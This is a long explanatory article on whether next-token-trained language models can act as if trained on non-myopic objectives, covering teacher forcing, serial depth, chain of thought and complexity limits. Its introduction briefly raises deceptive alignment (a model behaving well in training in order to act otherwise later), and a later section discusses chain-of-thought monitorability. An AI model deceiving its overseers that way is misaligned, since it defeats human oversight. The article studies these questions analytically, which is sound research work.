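# Can next-token predictors that reason across many tokens approximate non-myopic objectives?

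## What do next-token prediction, serial depth and myopia mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train this next-token predictor on very large collections of human text, scoring one prediction at a time. Yet the finished models write programs, proofs and pages of step-by-step reasoning, where an early line often matters mainly for what it makes possible later. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in how the single-token score relates to this longer behaviour. Some of them have hoped that myopia, which means giving no weight to the future, would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to act differently afterwards. A myopic system would seem to have no motive to do this.

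### From single tokens to whole texts

The chain rule of probability links the single token to the whole text. The probability of a text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This is an exact identity that holds for any distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) infer from it, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, that for every distribution over sequences there is some next-token predictor that reproduces it perfectly when sampled one token at a time. Producing one token at a time therefore rules out no kind of text, including grandmasters' games and finished proofs. But the predictor must supply the exact conditional probabilities, and the right probability for the first move of a hard chess problem may take a long search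 to compute. The identity also does not guarantee that training will find such a predictor.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that starts with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network produces a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. After "all" is added to the text, "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the textbook's illustration. If the model then gives "fish" a probability of 0.5, the continuation "all the fish" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.17.

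Language models are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the correct one. The correct distribution puts all its weight on the token that actually came next, so the loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For "all the fish", the three losses, in natural logarithms, are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, which average 0.59. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce such averages.

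The three losses add up to about 1.78, which is also the negative logarithm of the whole continuation's probability. Lowering a model's total next-token loss on a text therefore raises the probability it assigns to the whole text. In this narrow sense, the loss already covers the whole sequence. But it has no term for how a prediction affects later text, because predictions don't change the text during training.

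### Training and generation

During training the model always reads the true text. If it puts most of its probability on "the" after "So long and thanks for", the loss penalises the low probability it gave to the true next word, "all", and the next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks for all". This is called teacher forcing, a name that goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989). Its large practical advantage is that a computer can work on every position at once, because the whole text exists beforehand, and each position gets its own loss.

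During generation, the model reads its own earlier output instead of true text. It produces a distribution over the next token, a sampling procedure picks a token from it, and that token joins the input for the next prediction. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) defines this step as "apply-and-append", in which a text X becomes X followed by f(X), where f is the next-token generator. In the notation of *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), training maximises log p(y_t | y_<t), where y_<t is the true text so far, while generation uses p(· | ŷ_<t), where ŷ_<t is the text the model has produced so far.

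Bachmann and Nagarajan think that much of the debate over next-token prediction goes wrong by confusing generation with training. The popular criticism that small errors compound is about generation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong and one wrong token spoils the answer, a 200-token answer will fail more than 86% of the time. Even a model that has learned nearly perfect next-token probabilities could fail this way, though a program that checks its output and backtracks might repair the damage. Their own concern is training. They argue that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate predictor on some tasks where a later token has to be worked out before an earlier one, and that checking the output afterwards can't then recover a plan the model never learned.

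### Columns of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, picture the transformer as a row of columns, one for each token of the input. Each column starts with a list of numbers that represents the token. The list then passes through 12 to 96 or more layers (strictly, blocks, each made of several smaller networks), and each layer revises it. A final component converts the result into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run through the layers, ending in the prediction at one position.

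Attention is the only component that moves information from one position's column to another. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum. To compute layer 10 at the word "it", the network takes the layer-9 results for "it" and all earlier words, gives more weight to those most relevant to "it" (perhaps "chicken" and "road" in a sentence about a chicken crossing a road), and adds them up. A mask blocks all later words, because training would be pointless if each position could read the token it was supposed to predict.

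So information inside the network can move up a column, or up and to the right into later columns, but never down. If a 96-layer model computes an intermediate result at layer 60 of the fifth column, the sixth column can read it only from layer 61 onwards, which leaves 36 layers to process it. The same is true of every later column. Adding columns lets the network do more computation in parallel, but no chain of steps within the network can be longer than the stack of layers allows.

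### Serial depth and chain of thought

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another between input and output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it precisely using circuits, in which each gate performs one simple operation on at most two numbers. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table could answer any question in very few steps.

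Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and then an activation function, which is a simple operation on a single number. The second takes 4 steps, because each unit multiplies its four inputs, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and applies the activation function. The output takes 3 steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which brings the total depth to 9. If each hidden layer had 4,000 units, a thousand times as many, the additions would take twelve rounds instead of two, and the depth would only roughly triple, to 29.

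Real models follow the same pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, each at its maximum text length. They calculate upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, low-depth circuits of any reasonable width cannot solve certain problems, including planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

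A transformer can get around this limit with a chain of thought, a run of intermediate tokens that it writes before its answer and then conditions on. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it gives 408. The "340" comes out of the model's last layer, and once written, it goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it in the next step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written tokens as working memory and points out that they are the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the text. How much depth this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes and what information they carry. The argument doesn't show that the text records all of the model's reasoning, or that a human reader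 could always follow it.

Some architectures depart from the column picture. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within one forward pass, and "latent reasoning" models feed lists of numbers, instead of words, back to the bottom of the stack. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that among models with published weights, depth still tracks the number of layers closely, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly obtained longer computations by having models write more. The evidence is less certain for unpublished designs. The paper notes reporting that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be looped, and a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If both are right, the column picture needs only a modest correction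 for Astra.

Chain of thought fits awkwardly with the training described above. When a model answers a question, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* counts only the last token as the answer and treats the intermediate tokens as auxiliary computation. Teacher forcing instead scores each intermediate token only as a prediction of what some author wrote next.

### Three senses of myopia

People often mean different things when they call next-token predictors myopic. A 2023 forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguishes three meanings.

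Cognitive myopia means not considering future tokens at all when predicting the present one. The next-token loss penalises this wherever the author of a text looked ahead, but only because it makes the prediction of the present token worse. For example, strong chess players consider replies several turns ahead when choosing a move, so a model that predicts moves in game records will predict theirs poorly if it never works out those replies.

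Prediction myopia (the post also calls it value myopia) means using each forward pass only to make its own prediction accurate. In the post's example, a text begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is very likely to be "is", and predicting it requires no geography. Yet interpretability work, which examines the numbers inside a network, finds the model already retrieving facts such as where the tower stands. According to the post, this happens because when a prediction late in the text is wrong, the training correction also reaches the earlier columns that attention drew on. A network may therefore give up a little accuracy on the current prediction for more accuracy on later ones. Commenters on the post thought this trade-off depended on limited capacity, since a network with spare capacity could compute everything both predictions need. The Eiffel Tower example is also weaker evidence against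 myopia than it looks, because features that help a later prediction might have been learned because they help the current one.

Consequence-blindness means choosing an output without regard to what that output will cause. In a slightly simplified version of one commenter's toy example, symbols come in pairs. A first symbol of 0 is always followed by another 0, while a first symbol of 1 is followed by something very hard to predict. If half the pairs in the data start with 0, a consequence-blind predictor gives a first symbol of 0 a probability of one half, and doesn't raise that probability to make its next prediction easier. The post argues that training on human text aims at this kind of predictor, because the text already exists and no prediction can alter it. The argument weakens once models train on text that they or other models have produced.

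The Eiffel Tower example and the toy case are easy to confuse because both concern later tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, the hidden computation in a column serves a later prediction. A model can do this without shifting its probabilities towards a future that is easier to predict, which is the question in the toy case.

Consequence-blindness also limits behaviour less than its name suggests. A consequence-blind predictor will still write schemes when predicting a novel about a schemer, because the schemer's words were chosen for their effects. All three terms can describe either the training objective or the resulting model, and the post warns that a myopic objective does not guarantee a myopic model.

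An objective is non-myopic when a token's score depends on what follows it, as a chess move's value depends on the rest of the game. Teacher forcing on human text does not score tokens this way. But the people who wrote the text often chose their words with later ones in mind, and when a model generates text, its tokens affect everything after them. To describe the resulting problem, some writers distinguish one-token reasoners, whose training optimises each output only as a prediction of the next token, from n-token reasoners, whose training also optimises early outputs for their effect on later ones. The question is whether a system trained to predict the next token can act as if its training had scored tokens by what follows them. What a model can compute, what its training rewards and what it does are separate matters, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another.

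## What separates a one-token reasoner from an n-token reasoner?

The two terms come from *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a 2024 dialogue between habryka and dxu on the forum LessWrong. They were discussing an earlier comment in which dxu said that a system needs goals when describing the desired outcome is easier than writing rules for every step towards it. A system doesn't need goals to play tic-tac-toe, because a short list of rules gives perfect play. Larger problems have too many possible paths for such a list to work, so the system has to search for actions that lead to the outcome.

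To habryka, language models seemed to break this pattern. They are trained on single steps, yet they wrote working code and were getting close to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Five years earlier, he would have said such problems clearly required reasoning about outcomes. He could picture a search over a whole written answer, but had trouble picturing one inside a single forward pass, where nearly all of the training pressure applies.

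### Why a token gets no credit for its effects

Training adjusts a network's weights by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A gradient could reward a token for its effects only if the token the model chose affected a later prediction. As habryka pointed out, teacher forcing prevents this, because the model makes each prediction from the true text, so its earlier guesses can neither help nor harm later ones.

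One commenter objected that errors in later predictions do lead to corrections in earlier columns, and habryka removed a mistaken claim about attention from the dialogue after the exchange. But these corrections pass through the hidden activations in those columns, not through the choice of a token, because the model doesn't choose tokens during training.

The example habryka returned to was restating the problem. People who work on something for a long time learn to repeat the question to themselves to keep track of it. A language model can read only a limited stretch of text at once, its context window, and once the question drops out, the model may have no way to tell what it was solving. Repeating the question every few thousand tokens would prevent this with few extra tokens, but a model that only imitates people will repeat it only as often as people do in writing. He made the same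 point about mistakes. People have learned from feedback to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray, but next-token training on human text never corrects the things that reliably send a model's text off course.

He guessed that a model could learn the habit from a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, remark that reasoning models trained this way often do learn to repeat parts of the user's request, though they give no count. Their experiments show that repetition can help even when nothing has left the window. Each position can read only what came before it, so when a list precedes the question, the model processes the list without access to the question. Repeating the prompt lets the model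 process the list again after it has read the question. Across seven chat models and a range of tests, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. One small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from 21% to 97% accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

The benefit mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). They expected this because such reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. So restating is useful and models do it, but all of these models were trained further after next-token prediction, so the results can't show which stage of training the habit came from.

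If researchers could record a person's mental state at every moment and train a network to predict each state from the one before, habryka thought the network would clearly end up reasoning over long chains, even though it was imitating one step at a time. He thought part of the difficulty was that text leaves out most of those states. A writer may think for an hour, look something up or delete a paragraph before writing the next word, and the model has to predict that word without having seen any of this.

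### Does short reasoning combine into long reasoning?

dxu's question was whether the mental operations a model has learned can be chained together indefinitely. NAND gates, which are simple electronic switches, can be chained this way, and enough of them in the right arrangement will compute any function. The example closer to language models was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

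As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A search program then plays out many simulated games from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it visits each move gives a new and usually better set of move probabilities, π. Training pushes p towards π, and v towards the actual result z, by minimising

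(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a term that keeps the weights small. According to dxu, the developers stopped each search after 800 positions during training, to save computing. In actual play the search can continue for as long as the clock allows. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and had a minute for each move in its match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. That allows almost five million positions per move, or 6,000 times the training limit. It lost none of the 100 games, and Silver and colleagues found that its strength kept rising with thinking time, faster than Stockfish's.

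dxu inferred from this that forms of reasoning rarely work up to some length and then stop working, and thought it very unlikely that language models had learned a kind of reasoning that fails beyond 2,048 tokens. habryka replied that he would agree if the models had learned 2,048-token reasoning, but he thought they had learned one-token reasoning.

The details of AlphaZero's training favour habryka's view. The move probabilities are trained to match the results of a search, and the value estimate is trained to predict the result of the whole game, so both targets depend on what happens after the move. Human text provides such a target only where its writers were looking ahead. AlphaZero also relies on a hand-written search program to keep track of the branches and average their results, while a language model has to do this in its own text. The two speakers agreed that the cases felt different,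 but dxu didn't see why the difference would stop reasoning learned on short texts from working on longer ones.

Later experiments on language models only partly support dxu. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can't reliably improve much beyond the lengths they practised. They stop early or repeat themselves, because such long text is unlike anything in their training. Specially designed training reaches about three to four times the practised length before the gains level off. In Wu and colleagues' method, the model reasons for a while, writes a one- or two-paragraph summary, then discards the reasoning and starts again from the problem and the summary. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its score on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 40% at that budget to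 nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens.

Short pieces of reasoning therefore did combine into much longer reasoning once each piece resembled what the model had practised. The procedure also repeats the problem at every turn, which removes the forgetting that worried habryka. When the model reasoned in one unbroken text, it could extend its reasoning much less than dxu's argument would suggest. These results are evidence about how far a model can extend reasoning it already has, but they don't tell us what next-token prediction alone would teach, because Wu and colleagues rewarded correct answers.

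### Ideal and bounded predictors

habryka said that a transformer greedily outputs the most probable next token, even if that token ruins its chances at the task. A commenter replied that this depends on how the token is picked. Suppose every text in a made-up language has two characters. In 60% of texts, the first is A and the second is a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. The other 40% are all "Bx". Always picking the most probable character produces A and then a digit, a text with a probability of 6%, even though "Bx" has a probability of 40%. Sampling each character in proportion to its probability produces "Bx" 40% of the time and each of the ten other texts 6% of the time, which matches the language.

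The chain rule guarantees the same result for any language, provided the next-token probabilities are exact. Greediness is a property of the sampling procedure. In the blog post *What does a language model model?*, Nagarajan makes the related point that the network by itself defines only a distribution over the next token, while the loop that feeds tokens back in defines the distribution over whole sequences. A different loop around the same network would define a different distribution over sequences.

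One-token and n-token reasoners don't differ if they are ideal predictors, meaning that all their conditional probabilities are exact. An ideal predictor already reproduces the true distribution of texts, so taking later tokens into account can't make it more accurate. It also doesn't need intermediate steps to work something out. If asked for the product of two long numbers, it gives the right probabilities for the answer whether or not any working comes first.

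In reply, habryka said he was talking about what training tends to produce in a real network. He gave the example of adding two numbers that are too long to add in a single forward pass. Writing some extra tokens would give the network enough serial depth to finish the sum and get all the following digits right, but he saw nothing in training that would make it write those tokens where they wouldn't appear in the text.

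Real networks are bounded predictors, whose size, depth and training prevent them from computing the exact probabilities. Suppose a network is trained on a collection of correct solutions, half of which show their working and half of which give only the answer. The network gets the answer right 95% of the time after writing out the working and 20% of the time without it. If it has learned to match the collection, it shows its working half the time and is right 57.5% of the time. A network optimised for the final answer would always show its working and be right 95% of the time. An ideal predictor would also show its working only half the time, but it would lose no accuracy because it doesn't need the working. The gap between the two networks appears because a bounded network's later accuracy depends on what it wrote earlier.

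Learning theorists study a related problem called misspecification, in which no setting of the network's weights reproduces the true distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that next-token training can then produce a model whose text gets worse as it gets longer, which does not happen when the network can represent the true distribution. How bad this looks depends on the measure of error. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, over true texts, the logarithm of a text's true probability divided by the probability the model assigns it. By this measure, the error due to the network's limits is at most a multiple of the lowest achievable error, and that multiple doesn't grow with the text's length.

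Earlier analyses used the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two probabilities. Under that measure, the corresponding factor grows at least in proportion to text length for any computationally practical method. Next-token loss adds up to the Kullback-Leibler divergence over a whole text (apart from a constant), so it is unsurprising that training does well by this divergence. But a network can be close to the best of its kind by Kullback-Leibler divergence and still be a poor choice for writing long texts. If a network of that kind could match the true probabilities exactly, the choice of measure would not matter, because the error would be zero under both.

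### Three meanings of joint optimisation

To illustrate the distinction, habryka described a two-token reasoner. Its training would generate all plausible two-token completions and use their joint loss to adjust the network. When dxu asked whether this would just be a one-token reasoner with an alphabet of a hundred tokens instead of ten, habryka said not quite, because the model would still write the tokens in order and condition the second on the first. In a 100-token reasoner, training would optimise the first 99 tokens both to be correct and to set up the hundredth. The meaning of this description depends on what the tokens are scored against, which it doesn't specify.

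If the joint loss is the negative log probability of the true pair of tokens, it is the sum of the two next-token losses, which ordinary training already minimises. Taken literally, then, this version of the two-token reasoner is an ordinary language model.

habryka instead suggested letting the model write a whole sentence and counting the characters that differ from the true one, though he wasn't sure this would work. It can fail in the made-up language, where the best-scoring output is "Ax", a text that never occurs. "Ax" matches the first character 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, so it averages one matching character. "Bx" averages 0.8, and an A followed by a digit averages 0.66.

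A commenter on the dialogue took the proposal to mean scoring text by the likelihood the model gives its own tokens, and tried this on "Once upon a time, there was a", using OpenAI's davinci-002. A normal 32-token continuation, about a little girl born with a special gift, had a total log-probability of −35.3. The word "a" repeated 32 times had a total of −23.5, which makes it more than 100,000 times as probable. The first repeated "a" has a probability of only about 1 in 11,000, but once the repetition is established, each further "a" has a probability of about 95%. The model still rarely writes this when sampled, because there are vastly more sensible continuations than repetitive ones. The commenter guessed that such repetitive text would appear about once in a million samples. But training a model on its own most probable outputs would mean training it almost entirely on repetitive text.

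In reply, habryka said the model would still be scored against the true text. A model that wrote "a a a a" would be wrong, since the story continues differently. The commenter accepted that they had misread the proposal. The example is still a good argument against rewarding a model for making its own text predictable.

Elsewhere in the dialogue, habryka gave a clearer case. A model writes a chain of thought, only the last character counts as its prediction, and reinforcement learning adjusts everything that led up to it. The early tokens don't have to match any existing text. When asked for 17 × 24, the model may write 340 and 68, or anything else that helps it reach 408. The objective is non-myopic because the early tokens have value only through their effect on what comes after them.

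The contrast between one-token and n-token reasoners depends on this meaning, which also shows a problem with the description of the 100-token reasoner. If the first 99 tokens must match the true text, they can't be chosen to set up the 100th, and where an author gave only the answer, any working counts as an error. The same applies to training a model to predict the next four tokens at once, which habryka later offered as roughly what he had meant. That method scores each position on more of the true text, but every token must still match it.

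### What longer contexts should change

If language models were one-token reasoners, dxu expected that some tasks below human level would remain unsolved no matter how much the models were scaled. habryka disagreed, and thought a large enough forward pass could do anything a person can. He predicted that without joint training, models "do not meaningfully get more dangerous" when they have a longer context, by which he meant more time to think about a problem. The strongest optimisation in such a model would go into predicting the next token, and any planning spread across its text would be a weaker by-product of imitating people who plan.

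dxu objected that this argument does not account for the training data, since a large enough model trained on the writings of a superintelligence would have to search ahead within a forward pass to predict them at all. habryka agreed and added that such a model would be superintelligent internally well before its writing showed it. They disagreed about whether imitation also teaches a model to make good use of its own written tokens.

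A clean test would start with a model trained only on human text written before reasoning models existed. Researchers would give it problems with many steps and let it write 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens before answering. They would repeat this with a copy that had received a little reinforcement learning for correct answers. If habryka is right, the extra tokens should help the first model only a little and the copy much more. He would be wrong if the first model improved about as steeply as the copy.

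The experiments so far fall short of this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes s1-32B, an existing model further trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning. Its developers lengthened its reasoning by suppressing the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait", and its performance improved with the extra computation. *e3* (2025) compares several small reasoning models and finds that most improve up to about 16,000 tokens and only slightly after that. A model trained only to imitate the output of DeepSeek's R1 benefited about as much from the extra length as models tuned with reinforcement learning. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), which also used "Wait" to make models continue, found that accuracy did not rise steadily with length in any model or dataset tested, and could fall.

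These results count somewhat against habryka's prediction, since imitation was enough to produce models that benefit from more time. But R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so its output already reflected which intermediate steps lead to correct answers. A model that imitates R1 may therefore benefit indirectly from joint optimisation. All three works also measure accuracy on reasoning problems, which is at best a rough proxy for the danger habryka's prediction was about.

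## How much serial computation do written tokens add?

Each written token feeds a result from the top layer back into the bottom layer, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can run up to (T + 1) × L layers in sequence. With 60 layers and 500 tokens, that is about 30,000 layers, compared with 60 for an immediate answer.

The amount of useful serial computation is usually lower, because each token passes on little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 17 bits, and the bottom layers receive nothing else from the top layer at the previous position. A token that is easy to predict from the preceding text carries almost no information.

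The count also applies only to generation. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the author's preceding tokens instead of its own. Training on a 500-token worked solution therefore never runs the 30,000-layer computation, and no gradient passes through it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study the limits of fixed depth by asking how a circuit's size and depth must grow with the length of its input. The class AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let TC0 circuits count, and so determine whether a long string contains an even or odd number of ones, which AC0 circuits can't do. NC1 limits each gate to two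 inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, though nobody has proved it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in AC0 if each number inside the network has a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC0, at least for numbers stored without an exponent.

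Writing tokens removes the limit that a transformer's depth puts on serial computation. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, one for each gate. Take a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The transformer first writes the value of "not x₁", which is 1. It then uses attention to find that 1 and the value of x₂, combines them with AND, and writes 1. Each gate takes only a few layers, and the transformer reads each written value back as input, so the circuit can have any depth.

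The proof puts the circuit's wiring into the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position in the text, and it allows a different network for every input length. The theorem therefore shows that suitable networks exist, but it doesn't imply that training would find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate T steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing T tokens. The same transformer works for inputs of every length, though the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length. It differs from an ordinary transformer in three ways: attention averages equally over the positions it selects, a position can't attend to itself, and the network can normalise chosen parts of a column's numbers separately.

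The power gained depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n:

- With about log n tokens, the model gains little or nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem where this many would help.
- With about n tokens, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states.
- With about n² tokens, it can determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.
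- If the number may be any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the first three amounts are roughly 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The limits on what the model can do apply to both ordinary and modified transformers.

In theory, ten written tokens add almost nothing, even though they give the model ten more passes through its layers, because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once. If each token is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 chains of ten tokens. The circuit can have a branch for each chain, check that every token in it is the one the network would have written, and take the answer from the branch that passes. All the branches run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. This method no longer works with 1,000 tokens,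 because it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches. The argument is about what some circuit could do, so ten tokens may still be very useful to a real network that has never learned a shallow method.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose objects A to E start in places 1 to 5, and a list of swaps follows. The task is to find which object ends up in place 1.

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
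| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| places 2 and 4 | C D B E A |
| places 3 and 5 | C D A E B |
| places 1 and 4 | E D A C B |

A model that writes the arrangement after each swap only has to look up the last arrangement and the next swap, then exchange two letters. It repeats this until it can read off the answer, E. Each line needs the same small number of layers, however long the list of swaps is. With five letters at one token each, 1,000 swaps take 5,000 tokens.

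A model that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps internally. The obvious parallel method is to combine them in pairs. The first two swaps together turn A B C D E into B E C D A, which the network can treat as a single rearrangement. It can combine the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth at the same time, leaving three rearrangements. The next round reduces these to two, and a third round reduces them to one. Six swaps therefore take three rounds and a million take 20, so the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, though slowly.

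No fixed number of rounds is likely to be enough for lists of every length. Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1 (five is the smallest number for which this holds). If NC1 is larger than TC0, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and modest precision will fail on some long enough list of rearrangements when it answers immediately.

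Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on lists of arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, each equivalent to at most four swaps. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, which is what guessing among the five objects would give. The networks that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved the task well, even with few layers.

Written steps also give a network more to learn from, so the improvement might have come from better training rather than extra depth. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements while reading the input. These networks got the same information during training but couldn't read the arrangements back in, and they failed on the five-object task. Feeding the results back must therefore have mattered. Ordinary next-token loss was enough to teach networks to do this,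 but only because Li and colleagues had put every intermediate arrangement into the training text.

### Problems that look more serial than they are

habryka's example of a computation too long for one forward pass was adding two long numbers. An algorithm can find all the carries at once, so addition doesn't have to be as serial as the swaps, even though people do it column by column, carrying as they go.

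In 4,738 + 5,267, the ones column adds up to 15 and produces a carry. Each of the other columns adds up to 9, so it passes on a carry if it receives one but produces none by itself. To determine whether a column receives a carry, the network only needs to find the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9. If that column adds up to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and if it adds up to 8 or less (or there is no such column), none does. For all three columns that add up to 9, the nearest such column is the ones column, so each receives a carry and the answer is 10,005.

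The method has three stages however long the numbers are: add each column, look up the nearest column that isn't 9, and adjust the digit. All the columns can do their lookups at the same time, which attention does well. Even adding n numbers of n bits each is in TC0, as Li and colleagues mention. So when a large model gets a long sum wrong without writing out its working, the number of layers is probably not the cause. Either the model hasn't learned the parallel method or it can't carry it out precisely enough. habryka's argument still applies to such a model, because extra tokens would let it use a serial method it knows. But the swaps are a better example of a problem where a fixed number of layers must eventually fail.

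Following a chain of k references can also take fewer than k sequential steps, even though it seems to require one step per link. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies this kind of task, called k-hop. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", which completes one hop. The occurrence of "b" before that one was followed by "c", which completes the second.

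A transformer can follow a chain of k links with far fewer than k layers. Once each position has found where its own link leads, it can look up where that place's link leads, which gives two hops. The next layer gives four hops, and the one after that eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding down. They also show that the depth must grow in proportion to log k unless the network is very wide. This result depends on a conjecture that parallel computers can't tell one large ring of N points from two half-sized rings in fewer than about log N rounds.

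Transformers also learned the shortcut in training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8, and six handled up to 16, the largest number tested. The trained networks' attention patterns also resembled the doubling method. By the formula, 30 layers could handle hundreds of millions of hops, more than could fit in any text a model reads at once.

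Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops in a string of length N, unless its width is at least on the order of N/k⁶ (counting attention heads and numerical precision as part of the width). For a million letters and ten hops, N/k⁶ is 1, so the result hardly restricts networks of practical size. Sanford and colleagues leave open how deeper networks with written tokens compare.

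Models do much worse when the links are facts stored in their weights. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked them to combine two facts without writing any intermediate steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was natural. These networks all have more than enough layers for two steps, but they have to look up the first fact early enough that a later layer stores the second, and learning the facts separately doesn't guarantee this order. Writing down the first result removes the problem because the second lookup can then start from the bottom layer.

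Some problems seem to have no such shortcuts. One is deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. It is among the hardest problems in P, and nobody knows how to solve any of those in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In theory, written tokens are therefore most valuable for computations where each result determines what to compute next and the steps can't be combined in advance.

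### Filler tokens and short chains add width

A model that writes a row of dots gets extra passes through the network, but it doesn't do as well as it would with real working, because a dot carries no result down to the bottom layer. With 100 dots, a 60-layer network still has only 60 layers in sequence, though it gains 100 more columns in which to work in parallel.

This can be useful for a problem with many independent parts. To find three numbers in a list of 14 that add up to zero, a network has to check 364 combinations, and different columns can check different combinations. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots* that early experiments on such filler tokens found limited benefits. Lanham and colleagues found that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues taught small transformers to use filler, but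 only by training them on worked reasoning that could be split into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues found that special "pause" tokens helped on a range of tests when included throughout pretraining, but gave mixed results when added only in later training.

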